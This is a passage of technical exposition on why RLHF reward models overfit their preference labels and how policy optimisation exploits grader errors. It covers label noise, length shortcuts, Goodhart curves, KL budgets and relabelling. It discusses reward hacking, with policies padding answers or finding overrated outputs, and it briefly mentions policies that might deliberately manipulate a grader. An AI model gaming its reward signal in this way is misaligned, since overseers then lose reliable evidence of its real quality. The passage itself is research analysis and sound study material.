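The three-answer example suggests why short training works. Zhu and colleagues show that one gradient step from equal scores gives each answer a score proportional to its wins minus its losses, so the score of an answer that labellers have compared only once can't move far in that step. Even if the third answer wins its only comparison, the scores are in the ratio 461 to −462 to 1, and the first answer still has the highest score.

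Several later papers report the same limit. *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a language model for businesses, reports that its reward model memorised heavily and its performance fell catastrophically when it was trained on the same data a second time. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) tried longer training for a reward model with 72 billion parameters and got the best results from one epoch. *RLBFF* (2025) treats overfitting after one epoch as a known property of Bradley–Terry models. It trained all its reward models for one epoch and its LLM graders for three, but didn't test whether the two types need different limits.

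*RewardBench 2* (2025) found that training a reward model for more than one epoch can help. The study trained reward models from many combinations of starting model and preference data, then selected the best from each combination. Of the 18 selected, eight had trained for two epochs. Several reward models trained for more than one epoch also produced good policies under PPO. But the study reported the best checkpoint from each PPO run, so these results would not show damage that appeared later in a run.

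The findings conflict partly because the two groups measured different things. RewardBench 2 mainly measures accuracy, which depends only on which answer scores higher, while OpenAI also tracked log loss, which depends on the margin between the scores. Suppose a grader matches 75% of the test labels and has the same margin on every pair. If that margin grows from 1.1 to 3, its accuracy stays at 75%, but its loss rises from 0.56 to 0.80. That is worse than the 0.69 of a grader that gives every answer the same score. Test loss can therefore rise because a grader is overconfident, even if its rankings haven't changed.

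Loss can also be a poor guide to when to stop training. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) found that checkpoints with a higher evaluation loss produced answers that won more comparisons, so stopping at the lowest loss selected a worse policy. That result concerns direct preference optimisation and may not carry over to reward models. Small differences in a reward model's test results can still matter. On Reddit summaries, Zhu and colleagues found that ordinary training and their own method differed only slightly in loss and accuracy, but the resulting policies differed considerably.

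### Training on the model's own predictions

Zhu and colleagues' method, *iterative data smoothing*, changes the labels as well as the reward model:

1. Give the recorded choice in every pair a label of 1.
2. Train the reward model for one epoch on the current labels.
3. Replace each label y with (1 − w)y + wp, where p is the probability that the model now gives to the recorded choice and w is a fixed weight.
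4. Return to step 2, and stop when the model no longer improves.

The language experiments used w = 0.7. If the model gives a recorded choice a probability of 0.9, the label falls from 1 to 0.93, and the best-fitting margin drops from infinity to 2.6. If the model gives the choice a probability of only 0.2, the label falls to 0.44, which slightly favours the other answer.

The method depends on scores and labels changing at different speeds. If a pair has many comparisons, the gap between its scores gets close to the correct value before its labels change much. If it has only a few, its scores barely move, and its label drifts towards one half because the model still scores the two answers about equally. The pair then has almost no influence on the scores.

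In the language experiments, Zhu and colleagues trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. The models began to overfit after one or two epochs of ordinary training, but with smoothing their test loss fell and then levelled off. When they trained a 125-million-parameter policy against the ordinary reward models, its gold score began to fall within a few thousand steps, whereas it kept rising with the smoothed models.

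These tests were favourable to the method. The researchers sampled the labels at random from the preferences of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, so the noise had exactly the form the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Real labels also contain shared biases, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that bias may contribute to overfitting. Smoothing offers little protection against such bias. If the model has learned to favour long answers, for example, step 3 moves contrary labels towards the same preference.

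Stopping at the right time also matters. If the process continues indefinitely, it can settle only where all answers have equal scores and all labels are one half, so the model loses everything it has learned. Zhu and colleagues designed a variant that could settle at the correct scores, but it performed worse and overfitted. They also restored the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss after each epoch, which probably explains some of the method's stability.

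### Shortcuts that held-out data does not reveal

A reward model can fit its labels badly by learning the wrong rule, as well as by memorising individual labels. When there are few labels, several rules may explain them equally well. If labellers chose the longer summary in most training pairs, the model could learn to score summaries by quality or by length.

Some of these alternative rules fit only by chance. Suppose the correct rule matches 15 of 20 noisy labels, and the network could also use any of 10,000 irrelevant features, each of which favours one answer in a pair at random. About 200 of those features will also match at least 15 labels. With 100 labels, probably none would match 75 or more. More labels from the same source quickly eliminate such rules.

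A *shortcut* is harder to remove because it does predict the labels. Suppose people choose the longer answer in 70% of pairs, partly because longer answers tend to be more complete. A grader that only counts words will be right on about 70% of new pairs from the same source, almost as often as Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other. The shortcut also works on held-out pairs, so you can't detect it from the held-out score. It stops working when a policy learns to add words without adding content.

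*Patterning in Practice* (2026) addresses this problem in the Skywork preference data, where surface features do predict the chosen answer. The method estimates how giving each training pair more weight would change the reward model's loss on different parts of a separate benchmark, RM-Bench, then uses these estimates to reweight the pairs and retrain the model. The important step is using a second set of comparisons in which the shortcut predicts the worse answer. Stiennon and colleagues' edited summaries exposed the preference for length in the same way.

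In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model 25 times on different subsets of the data, with each preference pair in 20 of the subsets. For each pair, they took the average probability of the recorded choice under the 20 models trained on that pair and subtracted the average under the other five. A large difference means that the model had to memorise the pair.

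The researchers used two datasets, PRISM with about 58,000 pairs and Community with 137,000. Most pairs had high probabilities in both cases, and pairs with a large difference were rare. They trained only a small set of added weights (LoRA), which may have limited memorisation. A smaller set of runs with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

The pairs that the models memorised fit the account of growing margins. Training on a pair raised the model's confidence a lot when the user had strongly preferred one answer, but the strength of the preference hardly helped to predict the model's confidence on pairs it had not seen. Verhoeven and colleagues interpret this as the model increasing the margins of easy pairs to lower the loss, when it would do better to memorise difficult exceptions. The training objective for PRISM included the strength of preference, which probably explains part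 of the effect, but the pattern was similar in Community, where the objective did not include it.

The reward models also learned features of how the researchers had collected the data. PRISM contains answers from 21 language models, and which model had written each answer was the strongest predictor of memorisation. The reward models favoured the style of generally popular language models and had to memorise the cases in which a user rejected an answer from one of them. In Community, the reward models performed worse on unseen pairs from users with at most secondary education. Almost all of these users had joined in a second wave of recruitment, and the researchers found no difference in their English or their topics that would explain the result. On unseen pairs, the reward models relied too much on simple signs such as length and whether the answer complied with the request.

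### Whether capacity is to blame

The traditional explanation of overfitting is that the model has too much capacity for the number of labels. In its simplest form, the theory considers a finite set H of possible graders and n independent labels. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, every grader in the set satisfies

error on new pairs ≤ error on training pairs + √[(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)]

where |H| is the number of graders in the set. A network with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each can take 2^(112 billion) different forms. With Stiennon and colleagues' 65,000 comparisons, the last term is about 773, although no error rate can exceed 1. To bring it down to 0.1, the grader could have only about 117 weights.

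The bound is correct but not useful for such a network, because it covers every possible setting of the weights, including those that training would never reach. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a book on deep learning theory, makes the same general point about bounds of this type for models that fit every training label. Training a reward model starts from a pretrained network and usually changes it only slightly, so in practice it can reach far fewer graders than |H|.

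Extra capacity can even reduce the error caused by label noise. In *double descent*, error on new examples rises as the number of weights approaches the number of labels, then falls as the model gets larger. For example, suppose a linear regression is trained on n = 1,000 noisy numerical labels, with p independent features of equal strength and one weight for each feature. When several sets of weights fit the labels exactly, training picks the set with the smallest weights. The average squared error due to label noise, in units of the noise variance, is p/(n − p − 1) when p is below n − 1, and n/(p − n − 1) when p is above n + 1.

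The table gives the square root of this error for a typical new input. It also gives the largest error for an input of ordinary length, which occurs when all the small errors point in the same direction and is √p times the typical error.

| Number of weights | Typical error from noise | Largest error from noise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.33 | 3.3 |
| 990 | 10.5 | 330 |
| 1,010 | 10.5 | 335 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 32 |

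With 100,000 weights, the model fits every wrong label exactly but has a smaller typical error than the model with 100 weights. This is *benign overfitting*: the model spreads the effect of each wrong label over so many features that it barely changes the prediction for a new input. It also requires the true pattern to lie mostly in a few strong features. If the pattern were spread evenly over all 100,000, the fit would recover only about 1% of its variance from 1,000 labels. Pretraining may well supply such strong features, which would help explain why huge reward models learn anything from a few thousand comparisons.

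The other reassuring argument is that gradient descent favours simple functions. In linear regression, gradient descent starting from zero finds the smallest weights that fit the labels. Real networks are harder to analyse, but they also tend to learn simple patterns before complicated exceptions. This helps against random errors, which have no simple pattern, but it doesn't stop a reward model from learning to rely on length, because length is a very simple pattern. A smaller grader has the same weakness, and may have it more severely if it can count words but can't judge quality.

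This bias also does not protect against wrong labels if training goes on long enough. When a linear model separates all its training pairs, further training on the log loss gradually moves it towards the rule that makes the smallest margin as large as possible, relative to the size of the weights. The pairs with the smallest margins determine this rule, and many of them are likely to be mislabelled. Protection against wrong labels therefore depends partly on stopping training early.

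In one set of experiments, reward models with far more parameters than training comparisons still learned from very noisy labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models for one epoch on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. In some runs, random sampling reversed 33.6% of the labels. The best gold score still grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, although this curve fitted the noisy results less closely. Even the smallest network learned from the noisy labels, though it had 600 million parameters, or 2,000 for each comparison in the largest dataset.

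The sampling mostly reversed the labels of close pairs, where a wrong label does the least harm. *PaTaRM* (2025) flipped labels across all pairs equally and found that a Bradley–Terry reward model got steadily worse as flips increased, falling to chance under severe corruption. The reward models in *Beyond Binary Preferences* kept most of their accuracy with half the labels randomised, even after five epochs, and lost the least accuracy on safety questions. They were trained on graded preferences with a different loss, so an ordinary reward model might not tolerate five epochs as well.

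Aouad and colleagues also used the gold score to find the best amount of selection for each reward model, which a developer with only the noisy labels can't do. As a rough guide, their theory suggests that the useful KL budget grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the labels supports only about 0.7 nats more. The upper limit behind this rule holds however the developer fits the grader, but it assumes that the values of different answers are unrelated.

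A policy that searches for high scores can exploit a reward model even if the model's average accuracy is good. The table's last column gives the largest error such a policy could exploit if it could produce any input of ordinary length. Moving from 100 weights to 100,000 cuts the typical error from 0.33 to 0.10 but raises the largest from 3.3 to 32. A real policy has to write text and stay within its KL budget, so it may never reach the worst case. The small model also can't represent any part of quality that depends on features outside its 100, and the table doesn't include the resulting error.

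## How optimising the policy magnifies the grader's errors

Selection and training both favour answers with high scores. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the grader overrates it, so an optimised policy's answers are overrated more often than those in a test set.

Suppose a grader's score is the true quality of an answer plus an error. Both are Gaussian (they follow a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, and the error is unrelated to the quality. The policy writes 16 answers and the grader picks the one with the highest score. On average, the highest of 16 Gaussian draws lies 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the winning score is about 2.50 above average. In general,

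expected gain in quality = gain in score × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)]

The two variances are equal here, so the chosen answer is 1.25 better than average, half the improvement its score implies. A perfect grader would have chosen an answer 1.77 better than average. With 1,000 answers to choose from, the implied improvement is 4.58 and the actual improvement is 2.29. Cutting the error variance to a quarter, for example with more labels, raises the actual improvement from 50% to 80% of the implied improvement.

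Under this formula, the gap between the grader's score and actual quality grows with n, but quality never falls. Gao and colleagues, who derive the formula, point out that it can't explain their own results, in which the gold score rose and then fell.

### What makes quality fall

Actual quality can fall because the grader's error grows as the policy moves away from the grader's training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of a grader that prefers longer answers, even though length stops tracking quality once answers are far longer than any in the training data.

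The error doesn't need to favour bad answers on average. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, describe a grader that scores very good and very bad answers correctly, but adds a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 2 to any answer within one standard deviation of average quality. The error averages zero at every level of quality. Yet answers that score above 1 have an average quality of about 0.74, while answers that score above 3 average only about 0.34. Few answers are really that good, so most of those with such high scores are ordinary answers with a lucky error. (The paper gives 0 as the limit under ever stricter selection. By the same arithmetic the average eventually climbs back towards 1, but it goes no higher.)

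Quality can also fall when the error is unrelated to it, if the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Suppose that chance is 1/x³. One answer in a billion then has an error above 1,000. A policy that writes such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by more than 10 with a KL divergence of only about 0.15 nats from the original policy. Errors above 100,000 are rarer, but the policy can get the same gain by writing answers with such errors once in 10,000 times, which reduces the divergence to about 0.0024 nats. If the scores were Gaussian, raising the average by 10 standard deviations would require a divergence of at least 50 nats.

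Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any heavy-tailed error, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy, but no more true quality than it. If the error is light-tailed and unrelated to quality, and quality has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. The first result shows that bad policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy score and KL divergence would grow together.

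They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly Gaussian scores to 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model. An automated search for high-scoring text found a sequence that scored only about 2.6 points above average, and it was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence. A better search might have found a sequence that was easier to exploit, but on this evidence heavy tails are not the usual problem. They conclude that the fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments probably came from errors that depend on quality. Restricting scores to a fixed range would rule out heavy tails, including any that come from the unbounded margins of the log loss, but it would not fix errors that depend on quality.

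A low test error therefore doesn't guarantee low *regret*. A policy's regret is the quality it loses because it was optimised for the grader's score instead of for quality itself. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1 and a grader is exactly right except about one type of worthless answer, which it scores 2. The starting policy writes such an answer once in a million attempts, so the grader's average error is two millionths, and an ordinary test set won't contain an example. A policy optimised without limit writes only these answers, so its regret is 1, the largest possible. Requiring a lower test error doesn't prevent this, because the worthless answers could be rarer still.

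A limit on KL does help here. Writing the worthless answer every time requires a KL of ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats. With a limit of 3 nats, the policy can write it about a quarter of the time, and with 0.1 nats, about 1% of the time. Scoring cautiously also helps. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao that a policy trained on the best-fitting scores can fail, while one trained on deliberately pessimistic scores succeeds, provided the comparisons cover the relevant answers well enough.

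### The curves that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured

With their gold model standing in for human labellers, Gao and colleagues tracked both scores as a policy with 1.2 billion parameters moved away from its starting point. They measured that movement as d, the square root of the KL divergence, and found that two simple curves described the gold score:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β ln d)

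Here α describes how much optimisation helps at first, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and declines more slowly, returning to the starting level at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

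The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, and it still held. This test is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to existing data. They couldn't find an equally good formula for the proxy score.

The averages hide a lot of variation between questions. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The top answer out of 100 was a description of a tornado, which the proxy scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. The top answer out of 30,000 was a pothole, which had the highest gold score of all, 0.55.

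To see what determines α and β, the researchers varied the sizes of the reward model and the policy, the number of comparisons and the KL penalty.

With 90,000 comparisons, larger reward models did better across the whole range from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. In reinforcement learning, α was about the same for every size, while β fell steadily as the reward model grew. A larger reward model therefore made little difference at first but gave a later and higher peak. The labels in this sweep were never wrong, so we can't tell from it whether a larger reward model would also have fitted more label noise.

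More comparisons also gave higher gold scores and a smaller gap between proxy and gold, though the effect on α and β was less regular. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size had a validation loss close to 0.693, the loss from guessing. Above that point, larger models improved faster, but they didn't need noticeably fewer comparisons to start improving, which the researchers say conflicts with other results inside OpenAI.

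Small datasets also mean fewer training steps, so the reward models might just have needed longer training. The researchers tested this by training on 2,000 comparisons for four passes. The validation loss was 0.684, against 0.686 after one pass, and the gold score didn't change. One pass through 8,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655 and gave a much better gold score. Repeating the data therefore helped little. It also did no visible harm, unlike in the InstructGPT reward model, perhaps because these labels contained no errors to memorise.

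The researchers also suspected that reward models with the same validation loss would withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of their size or the amount of training data, and found weak evidence for this. If the pattern held for human labels, a developer could use validation loss alone to trade model size against data. Noisy labels make that less likely, because a reward model that shares the labellers' biases gets a lower validation loss as a result.

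A 6-billion-parameter policy did not find the grader's weaknesses much sooner than a 1.2-billion-parameter one. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The larger policy gained less, but only because it started from a higher score. A comparison of two sizes is weak evidence about policies far more capable than their graders.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier. At any given KL, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, so it widened the gap between them. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. Lambert states the opposite in his textbook, that a stronger penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL.

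They tested no policies capable enough to manipulate a grader deliberately, and they expect that the curves may break down for such policies.

### Two reward models from one set of labels

A developer without a gold model can get a partial check from the human labels alone. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) split Anthropic's comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained policies against one reward model and scored them with the other, using seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

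The two reward models gave similar scores at first. After about 150,000 training samples their scores diverged, and the model used to train the policy gave higher ones. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones. When small policies were trained against equally small reward models, the 52-billion-parameter reward model eventually gave the resulting policies low scores.

The two reward models were trained on different labels from the same source, so the gap between them mostly measures errors that come from the particular labels in each half, which are the errors that overfitting produces. The test does not detect errors caused by anything the two halves have in common, and Bai and colleagues note that the two models may fail in the same places.

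The selection model gives an idea of how much a bias shared by both reward models could hide. Suppose that quality has a variance of 1, the shared bias has a variance of 0.5, and each reward model also has an independent error with a variance of 0.5. When a policy selects on one reward model's score, the other's score rises 75% as much and quality rises only 50% as much, so comparing the two scores reveals half of the shortfall in quality.

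Early policies in the same project moved beyond the training data and often told people to seek therapy or professional help when they expressed any displeasure. The researchers traced this to harmlessness scores, which had reached the upper end of the range in the training comparisons while helpfulness scores were still well inside it. The labels also gave little information about good answers to harmful requests, because labellers handling those requests had picked the more harmful of two replies.

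### How much optimisation the labels can support

If the useful amount of optimisation depends on the number of labels, a developer needs to know how. Aouad and colleagues derived an answer in September 2026 from a simplified model. It has a large pool of possible answers, whose qualities are independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the pool relevant, so p measures how far comparisons made for one prompt are useful for another. The starting policy picks a relevant answer without regard to quality. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K,

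gain in quality ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The proof treats the two limits separately. For the KL limit it uses a standard inequality, which holds for any quantity f and any two distributions P and Q:

average of f under P ≤ KL(P‖Q) + ln(average of e^f under Q)

Let Q be the starting policy, P the trained one, and f the quality of an answer above the mean, multiplied by a positive number t. For Gaussian quality the last term is t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

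gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The data limit follows from counting the answers that labellers have compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a new prompt. The labels give no information about other answers, whose expected quality therefore stays at the average, so no policy can do better than picking the best of the relevant compared answers. The highest of N Gaussian draws lies on average no more than σ√(2 ln N) above the mean, and setting N = 1 + 2pM gives the formula. The 1 covers prompts for which no compared answer beats the average.

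This part of the proof assumes that the policy can find the best of the compared answers without error, so wrong labels can only reduce the gain further. It also does not refer to the grader, so the limit holds for any grader.

Because of the logarithm, extra labels raise the data limit slowly. With p = 0.01, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises it only from about 3.3σ to 3.9σ. The matching KL budgets are 5.3 and 7.6 nats, roughly equivalent to picking the best of 550 answers and the best of 5,400.

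Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to the limit if labellers compare every pair within a small set of answers. If the set is large enough, the share of comparisons each answer wins ranks the set well, even when the labels are noisy. But this guarantee requires p√(2M) to be at least 4, which means at least 80,000 comparisons when p = 0.01. With fewer comparisons, the theory still limits how much a developer can gain but gives little indication of how much she can achieve.

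#### The experiments

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and used their gold model to label pairs of answers. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on these comparisons. On 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers each, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n selection could reach. They also reweighted the same answers to imitate ideal training with a KL penalty.

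The peak gold scores show that returns to extra comparisons diminish very steeply. For the smallest reward model and clean labels, the fitted curve a + b√(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these scores, compared with 80.3% for growth in proportion to √M and 57.1% for growth in proportion to M. Across all reported settings, the √(ln M) curve explained between 94.7% and 99.2%.

It is less certain that the formula needs the square root. A plain ln M explained 99.0% in the first case, and did slightly better than √(ln M) for the smallest reward model with noisy labels (95.4% against 95.1%). The two curves have almost the same shape over this range. With the larger reward models and clean labels, √(ln M) fit better by a small but statistically significant margin.

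The Gaussian assumption is only roughly right. For all four prompts the researchers examined, the gold scores were skewed towards low values, so outstanding answers were probably rarer than a Gaussian distribution would imply. This hardly affects the upper limit, because the proof works for any distribution of quality whose upper tail is no heavier than the Gaussian one. If outstanding answers were much more common than under a Gaussian, the limit could be too low.

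The experiments show that the independence assumption is false. They used new prompts and new answers, so labellers had compared almost none of the answers that the reward models scored. Taken literally, the theory then predicts no gain. The gain was large because a reward model learns features that many answers share. The theory accounts for this only through the fraction p, which nobody can measure directly. The experiments therefore support the shape of the curve more than the theory's explanation for it.

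The researchers enlarged the dataset by adding prompts with 300 pairs each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The results therefore don't show the effect of adding more labels on the same prompts, which might help less. The researchers also didn't train any policy by reinforcement learning or use any human labels.

### Limiting, stopping and relabelling

The theory suggests raising the KL budget with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, but a developer still has to find the right starting value by experiment because p is unknown. Only the theory supports this rule, because the experiments fitted the height of the gold peak and not the KL at which it occurred.

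A KL budget set for best-of-n also doesn't carry over to reinforcement learning, which uses far more KL. Anthropic's runs typically stayed below 100 nats. Their KL penalty was 0.001 per nat, which takes only 0.1 off the score even at 100 nats, and Bai and colleagues thought it might be unnecessary.

Early stopping serves the same purpose without a penalty, but it needs a signal that training has gone too far, and the proxy score doesn't provide one. A second reward model trained on held-out labels can warn that the policy is exploiting the first model's overfitting to its labels. By the formula above, setting aside half of 100,000 comparisons for the second model lowers the data limit only from 3.9σ to 3.7σ (again with p = 0.01). Detecting biases that both models share requires fresh human judgements. Anthropic had crowd workers compare snapshots of a policy from different points in training,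 and found that the policy improved, but less than its reward model predicted.

Relabelling addresses the cause instead. The developer collects human comparisons of the current policy's answers, adds them to the data and trains a new reward model, which has then seen the kinds of answers the old one misjudged. Bai and colleagues did this roughly every week. To separate the effect of choosing better answers to label from the effect of adding more labels, they compared two datasets of about 44,000 comparisons each. One contained only answers from early models. The other was an even mixture of those answers, answers selected by an early reward model, and answers from policies already trained with RLHF. Crowd workers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture.

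Fresh labels are harder to learn from, though. Anthropic's final reward model matched 74% of held-out labels on the early answers, but only 67% on answers from the trained policies. As answers improve, more comparisons are near-ties.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports a more detailed test with four rounds of labelling and training. It used a policy of 410 million parameters, reward models of 70 and 160 million, and a gold model of 7 billion. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 prompts. After one round, the gold score collapsed once the policy had moved about 200 nats in KL, and ended below its starting level. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL.

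Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Part of that advantage comes from having more data, but a reward model trained only on the newest comparisons also prevented the collapse, with no more data than in the first round. When the reward models were small, averaging those from different rounds, a variant of the remedy in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), did no better than using the newest one. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

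Gao and colleagues had predicted these diminishing returns. If a policy covers a total distance d in k equal steps, with a new reward model for each, their formula for reinforcement learning gives an extra gain of βd ln k. The second round adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that each round starts from the previous round's policy.

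Of the methods Wolf and colleagues tried, starting each round from the previous round's policy worked worst. The first round was long enough for the policy to overoptimise, and later rounds with better reward models didn't repair the damage. Its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth round. Going back to the original policy at the start of each round was the most reliable method, although it discards the earlier training. A developer who wants to keep that training has to stop each round before the gold score starts to fall, so relabelling doesn't remove the need for early stopping.

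## The argument that a grader can be simpler than the policy

Checking a completed Sudoku grid takes a minute or two, while completing one can take an hour. If recognising a good answer is easier than writing one in the same way, there is an argument for spending scarce labels on a grader. It has four steps:

1. Recognising a good answer is easier than producing one.
2. The rule for recognising good answers is therefore simpler than the rule for producing them.
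3. A simpler rule takes fewer labels to learn.
4. Scarce labels are therefore better spent on a grader, which then trains the policy, than on training the policy directly.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a maze. Suppose the maze is a 100-by-100 grid with known walls, and people compare pairs of routes through it. A grader only has to learn which cell is the goal, so there are 10,000 possible graders. A policy that learns directly from the comparisons has to learn which of four directions to take in every cell, so there are 4^10,000 possible policies. By the classical capacity bound, about 610 comparisons are enough to keep a grader's error on new pairs within 0.1 of its training error, with 95% confidence. The same guarantee for a policy takes about 690,000. Once the grader has learned the goal, a planning algorithm can find the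 best route from any cell without more labels.

The argument goes back to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's work on *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers an expert's reward function from the expert's behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes their view that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". For example, a driver's movements depend on every car nearby, but her aims are just to arrive, stay on the road and hit nothing. For large problems, Ng and Russell's paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), approximates the reward with a linear function that has few parameters, so its rewards are simple by design.

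### Why a grader should add nothing

The maze example works because the grader chooses from far fewer rules than the policy. If the grader could give any score to any step in any cell, it would choose from at least as many rules as the policy, and its advantage would disappear. Graders for language models don't usually choose from far fewer rules, since developers tend to build the grader from the same network as the policy.

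Swamy and colleagues prove a general version of this objection. It starts from the fact that every policy can also act as a grader:

1. Take a grader with scores r. The policy that maximises its average score plus a bonus for varied output (the policy's entropy) writes each answer with a probability proportional to e^r.
2. For two answers to the same prompt, log π(A) − log π(B) therefore equals r(A) − r(B). If the grader gives the two beach summaries 1.2 and 0.4, this policy writes A 2.2 times as often as B.
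3. The policy's log probabilities can replace the scores in the Bradley–Terry model, so that P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(log π(A) − log π(B)). The predicted chance of choosing A is 0.69 either way.
4. If the grader and the policy can represent the same scoring functions, fitting either of them to the labels is the same problem with the same solution. Optimising a policy against the fitted grader then leads back to the policy that direct fitting would have found.

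A second theorem covers training with a KL penalty, where the direct method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Both theorems assume perfect optimisation, and the second also assumes that the network can represent the best-fitting policies. Neither theorem depends on the number of labels or on which answers people compared, so having few labels does not by itself give the grader an advantage.

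The labels also limit what the policy can learn about people's preferences. The policy learns about those preferences only through the grader, which learns about them only through the labels. By the data-processing inequality, each step can lose information about the preferences but can't add any. Scoring a million new answers with the grader adds no information about them either, because every score derives from the same labels.

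### Training through a grader wins anyway

*Offline* training, such as ordinary DPO, fits the policy directly to recorded comparisons. In *online* training, the policy writes new answers and a grader scores them. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on four public datasets, using the same loss for both and a separate preference model as the gold standard. Both overoptimised, but online training generally did better at a given KL divergence from the starting policy, and its peak was higher on every dataset. The researchers tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training, so if anything the comparison favoured offline training.

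Swamy and colleagues ran a tighter comparison on Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit summaries, with Pythia models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The offline policy learned from about 93,000 human comparisons by DPO. For the online policy, they first trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same network. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair for DPO. The optimiser, its settings and the number of training steps were all the same, so only the training pairs differed. (The policy wrote its summaries in one batch before training, so this was a mild form of online training.)

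GPT-4o judged summaries of 600 posts and clearly preferred the online policy's. A round of online training also improved a policy that had already finished offline training, and the resulting policy did better than one trained on the human comparisons a second time. The reward model had therefore learned something from the labels that the policy had not learned by training on them directly.

When Swamy and colleagues trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the comparisons, the online policy kept its win-rate advantage of roughly 10 to 12 points. This fits poorly with the simplest form of the argument, which suggests that a grader should help most when labels are fewest. Swamy and colleagues respond that the reward model may learn a more complicated rule as labels increase, but one that is still simpler than the matching policy. They predict that the gap would close with unlimited labels.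 The experiment can't confirm this, and a constant gap could also have a cause unrelated to the number of labels.

They tested several such explanations:

- **More pairs make the optimisation easier.** Adding posts that had no human comparisons nearly tripled the online training set but barely improved the result.
- **Reward models make better use of varied data.** The researchers replaced the human data with pairs written by a single policy and labelled by GPT-4o. A round of online training still improved the offline policy.
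- **Online training keeps the policy closer to its starting point.** Both versions used the same penalty for moving away, and the gap remained.

None of these tests is conclusive. Tang and colleagues also found that differences in data coverage and quality didn't explain the gap convincingly, and they attribute more of it to the sampling itself. In their experiments, offline training produced policies that were better at picking the preferred of two answers but worse at writing answers. Swamy and colleagues object that new samples contain no new human judgements, so anyone who favours this explanation still has to say how the samples help.

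### A search among policies with simple aims

In their own explanation, Swamy and colleagues drop the assumption that training treats all scoring rules alike. The grader and the policy may be able to represent the same functions, but training favours simple ones, even in a large network. If people's preferences follow a fairly simple rule, the reward model can learn it from few labels. The policy is then optimised for that rule, so the whole procedure searches only policies that are optimal for some simple rule.

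In the maze, there are 4^10,000 policies, but only about 10,000 of them take the shortest route to some goal from every cell (ignoring ties between routes). A learner restricted to these policies would need about 610 comparisons, the same number as the grader. Swamy and colleagues prove the general version: under assumptions like those of the first theorem, training through a simple grader gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly, but choosing only among policies that are optimal for some simple grader.

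Training a grader first can help without violating the data-processing inequality, because the extra help comes from the preference for simple scoring rules, which is an assumption about people and isn't learned from the labels. Direct training also favours simplicity, but in the policy, and a simple policy need not serve a simple aim. For example, always turning left in a maze is a very simple policy, but it is useless for reaching the exit.

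A developer might hope to get the same benefit by restricting direct training. The difficulty is that a policy chooses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so its probabilities have to take account of everything that could follow. For a partial answer s and a next token a, the score that the policy implicitly learns is

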